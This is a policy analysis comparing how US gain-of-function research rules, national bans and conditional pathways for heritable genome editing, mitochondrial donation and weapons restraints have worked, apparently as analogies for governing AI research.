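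HHS ended the pause in December 2017 by adopting a review process called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It allowed research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" under certain conditions. These were pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, which researchers had made more transmissible or harmful than in nature.

An agency such as NIH first had to decide whether a project it wanted to fund fit this description. If so, it referred the project to a group of HHS experts, who considered eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The group then made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow.

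The group reviewed four projects. It approved the two flu projects left over from the pause, with changes to reduce the risk, and NIH released their funding in 2019. NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two, which reached the group in 2019 and 2024. In the 2019 case, ASPR reports that the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed, while GAO reported that the group would have accepted it with more precautions and that NIH paid for a safer method instead. On either account, the review kept government money out of the riskiest part of that project.

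P3CO was therefore fairly strict with the projects it examined, but it may have missed others. The experts could review only what a funding agency sent them, and every referral came from a single NIH institute, which also paid for the research. The rules excluded natural pathogens, disease surveillance and work on producing vaccines. They also covered only HHS, and the Congressional Research Service (2022) found that no other agency appeared to have a similar review process.

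The wording also left agencies a great deal of discretion. They had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, a phrase nobody had defined. One expert told GAO that it could mean "more likely than not" or "certain". Both readings would exempt dangerous work from review. If 20 laboratories each ran an experiment with a 5 per cent chance of producing a pandemic pathogen, none would have to seek a review, yet there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would produce such a pathogen.

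Still, four reviews do not prove that officials overlooked hundreds of dangerous projects. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on an official list of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins, but most research on a dangerous microbe does not make it more dangerous. The NIH institute also let applicants remove or change work that would have needed departmental review, so the prospect of review may have discouraged some risky experiments before the experts saw them. A count of the proposals that researchers changed to avoid review would show how often that happened.

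### The policy of 2024 and the order of 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a wider policy, partly in response to the Covid pandemic and to concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, the policy extended special reviews to more experiments but was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy "vastly" expanded the list of agents and experiments that needed review.

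The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, so its effectiveness was never tested. NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" that week. In June, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) and a University of Maine summary, NIH ended funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest.

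The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. They took more than 14 months, so the suspension lasted well over a year.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The policy that the United States Government (2026) adopted on 20 July bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. It applies to every federal agency, and to any microbe that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials. Even bread mould probably qualifies. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes:

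1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

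A further condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm product and a rise in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

The second condition, which concerns consequences, does most to narrow the ban. Biologists routinely put antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria so that they can pick out the cells they have modified. A ban on all seven outcomes, regardless of consequences, could stop much of ordinary microbiology. The second condition prevents that, but it also makes the ban depend on a judgement of degree. The policy does not specify how likely harm must be before it "could" result, or how large it must be to count as significant.

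A similar problem affects the line between banned research and "potential" dangerous research, which the government may fund after an independent review. The difference is how likely the experiment is to produce one of the seven outcomes. An experiment needs review if relevant experts consider the likelihood "non-trivial" and is banned if the risk is "substantial", a term the policy does not define. This part of the rule is therefore a threshold ban based on a probability nobody can measure, despite its absolute language.

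The independent body also has a different job from the P3CO experts, who could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough and the laboratory took precautions. The new body has to make sure that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research at all, if necessary by changing the experiments. Benefits still matter to some extent because, under a footnote to the definition, readers should weigh possible medical products against the possible harm. It is unclear how much benefit would take an experiment out of the banned category.

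### Mirror organisms

The ban on funding mirror organisms depends much less on judgements of degree. The proteins of all known life consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules partly by their shape.

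Nobody has made a mirror organism, chemists could check whether a cell is one, and no industry depends on making them. These are good conditions for a comprehensive ban, although some scientists think it is premature. The boundary is less clear for earlier steps. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The policy mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, so it does not settle how close a laboratory may come to making a working cell.

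### Private money and computer design

The ban applies to federal funding and does not make the research illegal. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report dangerous research that they fund from other sources, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. A company with no federal money has no duty to report, though it might lose future grants if it ignores the policy. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation.

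Purely computational research also remains legal in most cases, even if its purpose is to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a project includes plans to make the agent. This exemption protects a lot of harmless modelling, and a computer file cannot infect anyone. But it also lets researchers design a more transmissible virus, which someone outside the federal funding system could then make. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

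### The dispute over the new policy

Supporters argue that a rule based on outcomes will stay useful longer than a list of microbes. HHS praised the policy for considering the consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". This argument is strong because a list cannot include an undiscovered virus. GAO had found another disadvantage of lists in 2023. Officials told its auditors that adding the Covid virus to the main federal list of dangerous agents would have burdened the clinics and laboratories diagnosing and treating patients.

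The policy also responds to the weakness of P3CO referrals. Funding agencies will be less able to judge their own work, though Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has argued that they will no longer be able to do so at all. Researchers and their universities will still make the first assessment, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects they declare harmless each year.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between banned and potential research "ambiguous as written" and warned that the penalties were high. ASM represents scientists whose grants are at stake, but its reading of the text is accurate. Researchers whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise that it meets the definition, they can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science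 money for up to five years.

These penalties give scientists a reason to report almost any doubtful case, because a review only takes time, while a missed case could close a laboratory. If researchers flagged only a fifth of the 200 to 300 NIH projects and proposals that involve listed agents, the new body would have 40 to 60 cases a year. Other researchers might choose safer subjects. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill" on infectious-disease research of all kinds (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

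Her claim about motive is hard to test, and the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long wanted stricter controls on this research, so his criticism carries more weight. He told Reardon that the possible ways to implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, a university confident in its containment might decide that a flu experiment could not plausibly harm society, while a nervous one might forbid any study of drug resistance.

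It is also uncertain how much society would lose from a restrictive reading. In its 2026 report, GAO found that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. In 2023, GAO had written that this type of research led to influenza vaccines. The benefits probably vary so much between experiments that a single estimate for the whole field would be of little use.

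### The paused tuberculosis projects

The projects NIH suspended in 2025 are a good test of the definition. According to a translated Science report that the Chinese site Huxiu republished, 40 of them were still paused in the summer of 2026, and about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so a laboratory leak would be very unlikely to start a fast-moving epidemic.

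Suppose one of these laboratories grows tuberculosis bacteria, exposes them to a common drug, and studies the survivors to learn which mutations protect them. Doctors could use the results to test whether a patient's infection will respond to the drug. The table compares this invented project with three others, based on a plain reading of the 2026 policy.

| Experiment | Does it seek a listed outcome? | Could it seriously harm society? | Likely status |
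| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets | Yes | Yes, through a pandemic | Banned |
| Building a mirror bacterium | Yes | Yes, if the 2024 warning is right | Banned |
| Selecting drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria | Yes | Disputed | Banned or unrestricted |
| Designing a virus only on a computer | Perhaps | Perhaps | Usually exempt |

The definition is easy to apply to the ferret experiments that started the dispute, but much harder to apply to the tuberculosis project. The project deliberately produces resistance, so whether the definition covers it depends on the consequences. Resistant strains already infect hundreds of thousands of people a year, and one more in a secure laboratory would add very little to that danger. Still, tuberculosis kills more than a million people annually, so any work on resistance can easily be called dangerous. The project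 should probably be free to continue, though a cautious official could reasonably cite the word "could" in the definition and refuse.

Read literally, the policy does not offer this project the middle option of a review, because research counts as "potential" when its outcome is uncertain. This experiment is meant to produce the outcome, and only the consequences are uncertain. Officials may send such cases to the review body anyway. The article on Huxiu says the body is for projects whose category is unclear, which would be a sensible way to use it.

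Some of the other suspensions are harder to defend. NIH also paused studies of the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses, although these projects did not use the viruses directly. It is hard to see how work on antibodies alone could make a pathogen more dangerous.

The delay has itself become a serious problem. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. The government's deadline for establishing the review body was 18 October, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage in the policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. In early December ASPR's page for the new reviews listed no cases. According to the page, a federally funded research centre would run the body, with details to follow.

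Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. If a university took until then, and the independent body needed its full 90 days, a project suspended in June 2025 would wait 22 months, until April 2027, for a recommendation. In that time, a laboratory could lose its staff and a doctoral student could have to find another subject. If the tuberculosis projects were among the first that the body released, with published reasons, other researchers would have a much better idea of which research is restricted.

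### Why the rules kept changing

The pauses of 1974 and 2014 both ended once scientists or officials had written guidance to replace them. The first lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference, and the second lasted more than three years. Both could use rough definitions because everyone expected them to end, and in 2014 NIH could also grant exceptions. A permanent ban needs a better definition because a mistake may end a line of research for good. Any ban on automated AI research would face the same difficulty.

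P3CO replaced the 2014 pause, which covered too much research, with a review that may have covered too little. The 2024 policy tried to correct this by widening the review, but it collapsed a day before it was due to take effect. Since no research had been reviewed under it, its collapse is not evidence against wider reviews. It does show how easily a new president can discard rules that rest on executive authority. The 2026 ban, which Bhattacharya presented as the first explicit prohibition on this research, has the same weakness.

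These changes mostly followed accidents, the pandemic and an election rather than new measurements of risk. Nobody knows whether a laboratory caused the Covid pandemic, so people who disagree about its origin reasonably want different rules. Better records would help officials with questions they can answer, such as how often enhanced pathogens infect laboratory workers and how many risky proposals researchers withdraw.

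Congress could make a rule more durable by putting it in a statute. Without one, the next president could replace the 2026 policy as quickly as Trump replaced the 2024 policy. A statute could also cover private laboratories, which a funding rule cannot. GAO lists a Senate bill from February 2025 that would deny federal grants to institutions conducting certain gain-of-function research, and two from March that would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk work.

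## Prohibition or conditional permission for heritable genome editing

No country explicitly permits heritable genome editing, and at least 75 prohibit it. The only children known to have been born from edited embryos are the three from He Jiankui's experiment in China. Prohibition appears to have worked so far, but editing embryos has also been too unreliable for most doctors to want to try it, so it is not yet clear whether the bans would hold if the technique became reliable. Britain has tried conditional permission with a related technique, mitochondrial donation. It has kept licensing within narrow limits since 2015, although clinics abroad now sell the technique for purposes that Britain does not allow.

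### Where the law stands

Heritable editing is easier to define than dangerous gain-of-function research because most of the rules concern one physical act, placing an edited embryo in a womb. In many countries, a laboratory can legally edit an embryo and study it for a few days.

The main treaty is the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe agreement on human rights in medicine that opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows doctors to change the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. Doctors may still give a cancer treatment that might accidentally alter a patient's sperm, because that is not the treatment's aim. The treaty binds 29 European countries, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. Britain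 and Germany never signed, Britain because it found the treaty too restrictive on embryo research and Germany because it found other parts too permissive. The convention has no inspectors, so members have to enforce Article 13 through their own laws.

Some countries have made heritable editing a crime. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) lists Germany, Canada and Australia among the countries that ban it by statute. Canada's maximum penalty is ten years in prison and Australia's is fifteen. The Canadian law, quoted in *Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, forbids altering a cell or embryo so that the change "is capable of being transmitted to descendants". That wording can cover laboratory research on embryos that nobody intends to implant.

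The United States relies on a budget clause instead. A company that wants to test a new treatment in people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money receiving applications that involve heritable changes to embryos, so the 30 days never start. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the clause appears again in the spending legislation for fiscal year 2027, as Section 734. The clause does not stop private laboratories from editing embryos for research, but it prevents the FDA from examining a company's evidence, however good.

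*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. The table shows how those 96 countries treat edited embryos.

| Policy | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
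| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| Not addressed | 18 | 56 |

The five countries with exceptions for pregnancies are Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates.

Two of the survey's four authors work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for a permanent ban, but their *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* reproduce the policy texts, so anyone can check the classifications. More seriously, the count gives a guideline the same weight as a criminal law. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes an earlier survey of 39 countries that found 25 with bans in legislation and four with bans only in guidelines, including China, where He Jiankui worked.

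### How scientific bodies changed their advice

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible" to create genetically modified children until two conditions were met. Scientists had to resolve the safety problems, and there had to be broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. (The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same pair of conditions for AI.)

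The US National Academies took a more permissive position in February 2017. Their committee thought clinical trials might become acceptable if the disease was serious, the parents had no reasonable alternative, and doctors changed a well-understood gene to a version that is common and harmless. It also asked for strict oversight, follow-up over several generations and safeguards against other uses. It wanted continuing public debate but did not require broad agreement first. Few other organisations went as far, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of their statements.

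He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins 21 months later. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and had tried to disable their embryos' CCR5 gene, which encodes a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. This was medically unnecessary because clinics could already separate sperm from the virus. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. He was charged with practising medicine illegally because the rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty.

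Even in the week of the announcement, scientific leaders did not call for a simple ban. The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, said the risks were too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, meaning the steps that take a treatment from the laboratory to patients. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes their statement.

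Eric Lander and 17 others from seven countries objected to moving that fast. In a call for a moratorium published in *Nature* in March 2019, they suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and found broad support among its own people. They accepted that "nations might well choose different paths", according to the text reposted by UNAM Global. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research on embryos or treatments that change only a patient's non-reproductive cells.

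Lander then joined the international commission that the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society had set up to define the pathway. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), found that nobody could yet edit embryos safely enough. It described what a country would have to require if it permitted the practice, but took no position on whether any country should.

In May 2025, three organisations that represent the gene-therapy field asked for a longer, ten-year halt. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that the technique is unsafe and that the world lacks the regulation and ethical agreement needed to use it. The groups want stronger legal bans, no funding or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment. BioNews' *International call for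 moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that their statement has no legal force.

Members of these organisations develop treatments that edit patients' non-reproductive cells, and the groups say that premature use of heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. They therefore have an interest in the debate, but the 2020 commission largely agreed with them about safety. One of their leaders also said that there was "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing, which is too strong, because a few couples have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them.

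### The 2020 commission's conditions

The commission's recommendations amount to a detailed conditional pathway for the first uses:

| Condition | What it demands |
| --- | --- |
| Serious single-gene disease | A fault in one gene causes severe illness or early death. This excludes common conditions such as diabetes, and any enhancement. |
| A common, harmless replacement | Scientists change the faulty sequence to one that is already common in the local population and known not to cause the disease. |
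| No needless editing | No child may come from an embryo that was healthy before scientists edited it. |
| No good alternative | Either all the couple's embryos would have the disease, or at most 25 per cent would be free of it and the couple has already tried embryo testing at least once without success. |
| Laboratory evidence | Tests on a substantial number of human embryos show the intended edit, no other changes at that site, no extra mutations elsewhere and no mixture of edited and unedited cells. |
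| Checks on each embryo | The embryo develops normally for about five days, and a sample of its cells contains the intended edit and no unintended ones. |
| Follow-up | Doctors monitor the pregnancy and follow the children into adulthood. |
| A competent national regulator | After a public debate, the country reviews each application separately, publishes details of those it approves and punishes breaches. |
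| International review | Independent scientists assess the evidence, a second body considers any new type of use, and there is a way to report rogue work. |

The "no good alternative" condition excludes most couples who carry a genetic disease. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of being free of the disease. If a clinic can test five embryos, the chance that all five have it is about 1 in 1,000. That chance rises to about 24 per cent when each parent has one copy of a dominant disease gene, because only a quarter of their embryos are healthy. Even fewer couples would have only affected embryos.

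The ban on needless editing is hard to comply with when some of a couple's embryos are healthy. Scientists would usually edit at the single-cell stage, when testing an embryo would destroy its only cell. They would have to identify the affected embryos another way before editing, or discard any healthy ones they had edited.

Checking the result of an edit is also difficult. The standard editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell sometimes repairs the cut with errors. An embryo can also end up as a mosaic, with the edit in only some of its cells. If an embryo has 100 cells, 10 of them unedited, and a clinic samples five at random, there is a 58 per cent chance that all five will contain the edit and the embryo will pass. Testing every cell would reveal any unedited ones but destroy the embryo.

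Newer tools may solve part of this. Base editing changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, according to *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026). But specialists at a South African meeting in October 2026 still regarded unintended changes and mosaic embryos as major obstacles.

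The pathway currently works as a moratorium because nobody can satisfy its conditions. The moratorium has no fixed end date and would lift once the evidence was good enough and a country chose to go ahead.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Some faults in this DNA cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the nucleus, which contains nearly all the parents' genes, from an egg with faulty mitochondria into a donor's egg whose nucleus has been removed. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so the change is heritable.

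British law permits mitochondrial donation through an exception to a general ban. Clinics may not implant an embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. It approved regulations creating that exception in February 2015, with the House of Commons voting 382 to 128 in favour. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, licenses the clinics and approves a case only if the patient's children would face a significant risk of serious disease.

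The system has been slow. The HFEA licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017. By April 2023 fewer than five children had been born, according to Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’*. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births. The Center for Genetics and Society notes that 22 women had undergone the procedure. According to the Taipei Times (2025), all eight children were healthy at birth and had developed normally, with little or no faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood. The oldest was only two, so these results cannot rule out later problems.

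Andy Greenfield, an Oxford specialist who had served on the 2020 commission, told reporters that the births depended on years of law-making, regulation and public consultation as well as on science. But this approach was so slow that some women who wanted children in 2015 would have been too old by the time the clinic could treat them.

Britain has not widened the exception. Its clinics still cannot use mitochondrial donation to treat infertility, and it still bans editing the nuclear DNA of embryos for reproduction. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* predicted in 2020 that the mitochondrial law would probably lead to permission for nuclear editing, but so far it has not.

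This is encouraging evidence for conditional pathways, but mitochondrial donation was an unusually easy case. The technique replaces one natural set of 37 genes with another without editing DNA, and it offers no obvious way to make a child taller or cleverer. A licence for nuclear editing would probably face much more pressure to expand.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Embryo research also provides an example of a numerical limit. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around that time, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and at least a dozen other countries adopted it in some form. Some rules end research at 14 days or at the first sign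 of the streak, whichever comes first.

The 14-day limit was a compromise between people who wanted no embryo research and people who saw no moral difference between day 13 and day 15. It was easy to obey because for three decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for much more than a week. In 2016, two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit.

Scientists began to press for a change once they could grow embryos to the 14-day limit. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work and recommended reviewing them case by case, where national law allowed. In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the British limit to 28 days, which would require an act of Parliament. Supporters argue that studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks could explain many miscarriages and birth defects.

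This may be a sensible adaptation, since the extra research could do a lot of good. But the numerical limit lasted so long mainly because it constrained nobody. The same may be true of the bans on heritable editing, which have so far prohibited something few competent scientists thought they could do safely.

### Does a pathway make use more likely?

Opponents of conditional permission argue that defining the conditions for a practice makes it seem inevitable. They can point to He Jiankui, who cited the 2017 US report to support his project. His experiment failed most of that report's criteria, since HIV is not a genetic disease and the couples had safer options. He seems to have treated the report as permission while ignoring its conditions. A flat statement that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo would have been harder to misread.

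It might not have stopped him, though. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, and the court found that his team had forged ethics documents. Someone willing to forge documents could evade either a ban or a licensing system. Since the commission published its much more detailed pathway in 2020, no country has opened one and nobody has publicly confirmed another birth.

Clear conditions may also make misconduct easier to recognise. If a doctor offers to edit embryos for higher intelligence, a regulator can point to a published standard that the offer clearly fails. But companies can also work towards meeting the conditions, and one that meets them will have a strong argument for approval. People who think heritable editing is always wrong therefore have good reason to oppose the pathway, while those who object mainly to the danger have much less reason to.

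### Work abroad and private companies

Supporters of conditional permission reply that bans push the work into places with less oversight. The clearest example is the first birth from mitochondrial donation to prevent disease, in 2016. John Zhang, a fertility doctor, created five embryos in New York and sent one to Mexico for implantation. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The fertility industry is 3-person IVF’s ultimate prize*, he said he chose Mexico to avoid American regulation.

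Zhang later advertised the technique to older women who had no mitochondrial disease. The FDA told him to stop in August 2017, and he took down his company's website and agreed to comply, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. The ban failed to prevent the first birth, but it restrained a doctor who still worked in the United States.

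It has had less effect on clinics elsewhere. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper summarising an investigation by *Nature*, reports that a clinic in Kyiv offers packages from $7,400. The clinics claim that a donor's mitochondria can rejuvenate an older woman's eggs, but the evidence is poor. In one trial, babies were born to three of six women under 36 but only three of 19 women aged 36 to 39. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the technique helped anyone. Another trial, with 30 participants, produced one birth. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy of the Center for Genetics and Society described a further investigation by the news site STAT, which found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the procedure to foreigners.

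Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that recent studies show the technique can help infertile patients, and that American restrictions therefore harm them. The two trials above don't support a claim that strong. She would have a stronger argument for allowing proper trials, which the budget clause also prevents.

The trade in infertility treatment is only partly an effect of bans. A legal pathway can reduce travel only among the patients who are eligible for it. Britain's pathway excludes infertility, so infertile patients there have the same reason to travel as Americans. Demand also predates the British law. An American clinic was injecting material from donors' eggs into the eggs of infertile women in the 1990s, until the FDA intervened in 2001.

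The same limit applies to companies that want to edit embryos. In September, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded by Cathy Tie that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. It was testing its technology on cells. Another American company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million by late 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans contain exceptions. In November 2025, reports of such plans led the gene-therapy organisations to repeat their call for a moratorium (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

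The American budget clause gives these companies a reason to look abroad, because the FDA cannot review their applications however strong their evidence is. If the FDA could review applications, the companies would at least learn what evidence they lacked, even if it refused them all. But a pathway as narrow as the commission's would serve very few customers. If a company needed a thousand couples a year to cover its costs and only fifty qualified, it would still be tempted to move or to lobby for looser conditions.

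### Is a renewable moratorium different from a ban?

A moratorium stops the same work as a ban while it is in force, but it ends if governments do nothing. Canada's ban continues until Parliament repeals it, while the five-year halt that Lander's group proposed would have lapsed in 2024 unless renewed.

Renewal can become routine. Congress has to adopt the American budget clause again with each spending law, and it has done so for more than a decade. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, but the full committee restored it within weeks. A patient or company affected by the clause would have noticed little difference from a permanent ban. But opponents have a chance each year to remove it by changing a few lines of a large bill.

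A moratorium can also unite people who disagree about the final goal. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, Lander has stressed that a halt is not an end in itself. The Center supported the same halt but hoped it would lead to a permanent ban. Including both views made the coalition larger, but it would probably have split when the five years ended.

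An end date also affects investors. A company can raise money in 2026, expecting a ten-year halt to end in 2035, and spend the intervening years on laboratory research. That investment would be much riskier under a permanent ban. If governments want a moratorium to leave the decision open, they should set out in advance what evidence would justify ending it, because the industry may otherwise treat the end date as a commitment.

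### South Africa and China in late 2026

South Africa came closest to moving from prohibition towards permission. Its 2024 research ethics guidelines included a section on heritable editing, which some readers took as permission. The National Health Research Ethics Council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups asked for wider consultation, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The council has said neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorised heritable editing as a treatment.

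Lawyers disagree about whether section 57 of the act, which prohibits reproductive cloning, also covers editing. At a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should protect access to heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. The meeting reached no decision. If a court accepted Thaldar's argument, South Africa could end up permitting the practice before the government had a system to regulate it.

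China, by contrast, has tightened its rules. In 2019 it introduced fines of up to $15,000 and five-year research bans for violations, according to Scientific American. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Ethical guidelines issued in 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing. These laws correct the weakness that the He case exposed, though China has not yet had to use the new offence in a case as prominent as his.

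There is still little international enforcement. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Six years earlier, the commission had recommended an international system for reporting rogue work.

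### What would show which approach restrains better

The number of edited children is not yet useful for comparing prohibition with conditional permission. No country has a pathway for permitting heritable editing of the nuclear genome, so the bans have no comparison group, and one known experiment is too little evidence to reveal a pattern.

Mitochondrial donation is a better comparison. Britain licenses it to prevent disease, the United States blocks it, and neither country permits it for infertility. If clinics in Ukraine, Greece and Cyprus recorded where their patients came from and why, researchers could compare British and American travel. Suppose that, after adjusting for population, four times as many Americans as Britons went abroad to avoid passing on mitochondrial disease, but equal numbers went for infertility. That would be good evidence that the British pathway reduces travel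 for the use it covers. If the two countries had equal rates for both purposes, that would suggest the pathway makes little difference to travel.

The bans on editing nuclear DNA will be properly tested once scientists can edit embryos reliably. If ten years then passed without unauthorised births, the bans would have restrained people who had the means to act. If companies instead opened clinics in a few permissive countries within a year or two, the bans would have depended mostly on the technique being difficult. Secret births would be hard to count, so governments would need a way for clinic staff to report them and genetic tests to confirm the reports.

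A country that opened a pathway would provide the other half of the evidence. Its regulator could publish every application, including those it refused, so that outsiders could see whether approvals stayed within the original conditions. If approvals still met all the commission's criteria after a decade, that would be strong evidence that a narrow exception can last. If the regulator had gone from approving edits that prevent fatal childhood diseases to approving edits that slightly lower the risk of heart disease, opponents would have been right to fear the first exception.

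## How other weapons bans and ceilings have fared

Across the wider history of arms control, complete bans have a better record than ceilings and conditional rules, but states have usually banned weapons they could do without. The record probably depends more on a weapon's military value, the number of countries that have to agree and how easily compliance can be checked than on the form of the limit.

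### A survey of 44 attempts

Nuclear tests and missile exports are only two cases, and two others could suggest the opposite conclusion. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed many more attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They counted a restraint as successful if it limited what states did, even if some states violated it.

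In their account, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but most states have given up gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons because they are more useful. Even a limit that states want can fail if its terms are unclear, if states cannot detect violations or control their own forces, or if too many countries have to join. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to make little difference. States comply mostly because they fear rivals would respond in kind to a violation.

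The survey includes a table of 44 attempts, three of them ancient bans with unknown results. The other 41 divide as follows:

| Type of restraint | Attempts | Mostly successful | Partly successful | Failed, lapsed or collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans | 27 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Limits on quantity, use or export | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Unwritten restraint | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

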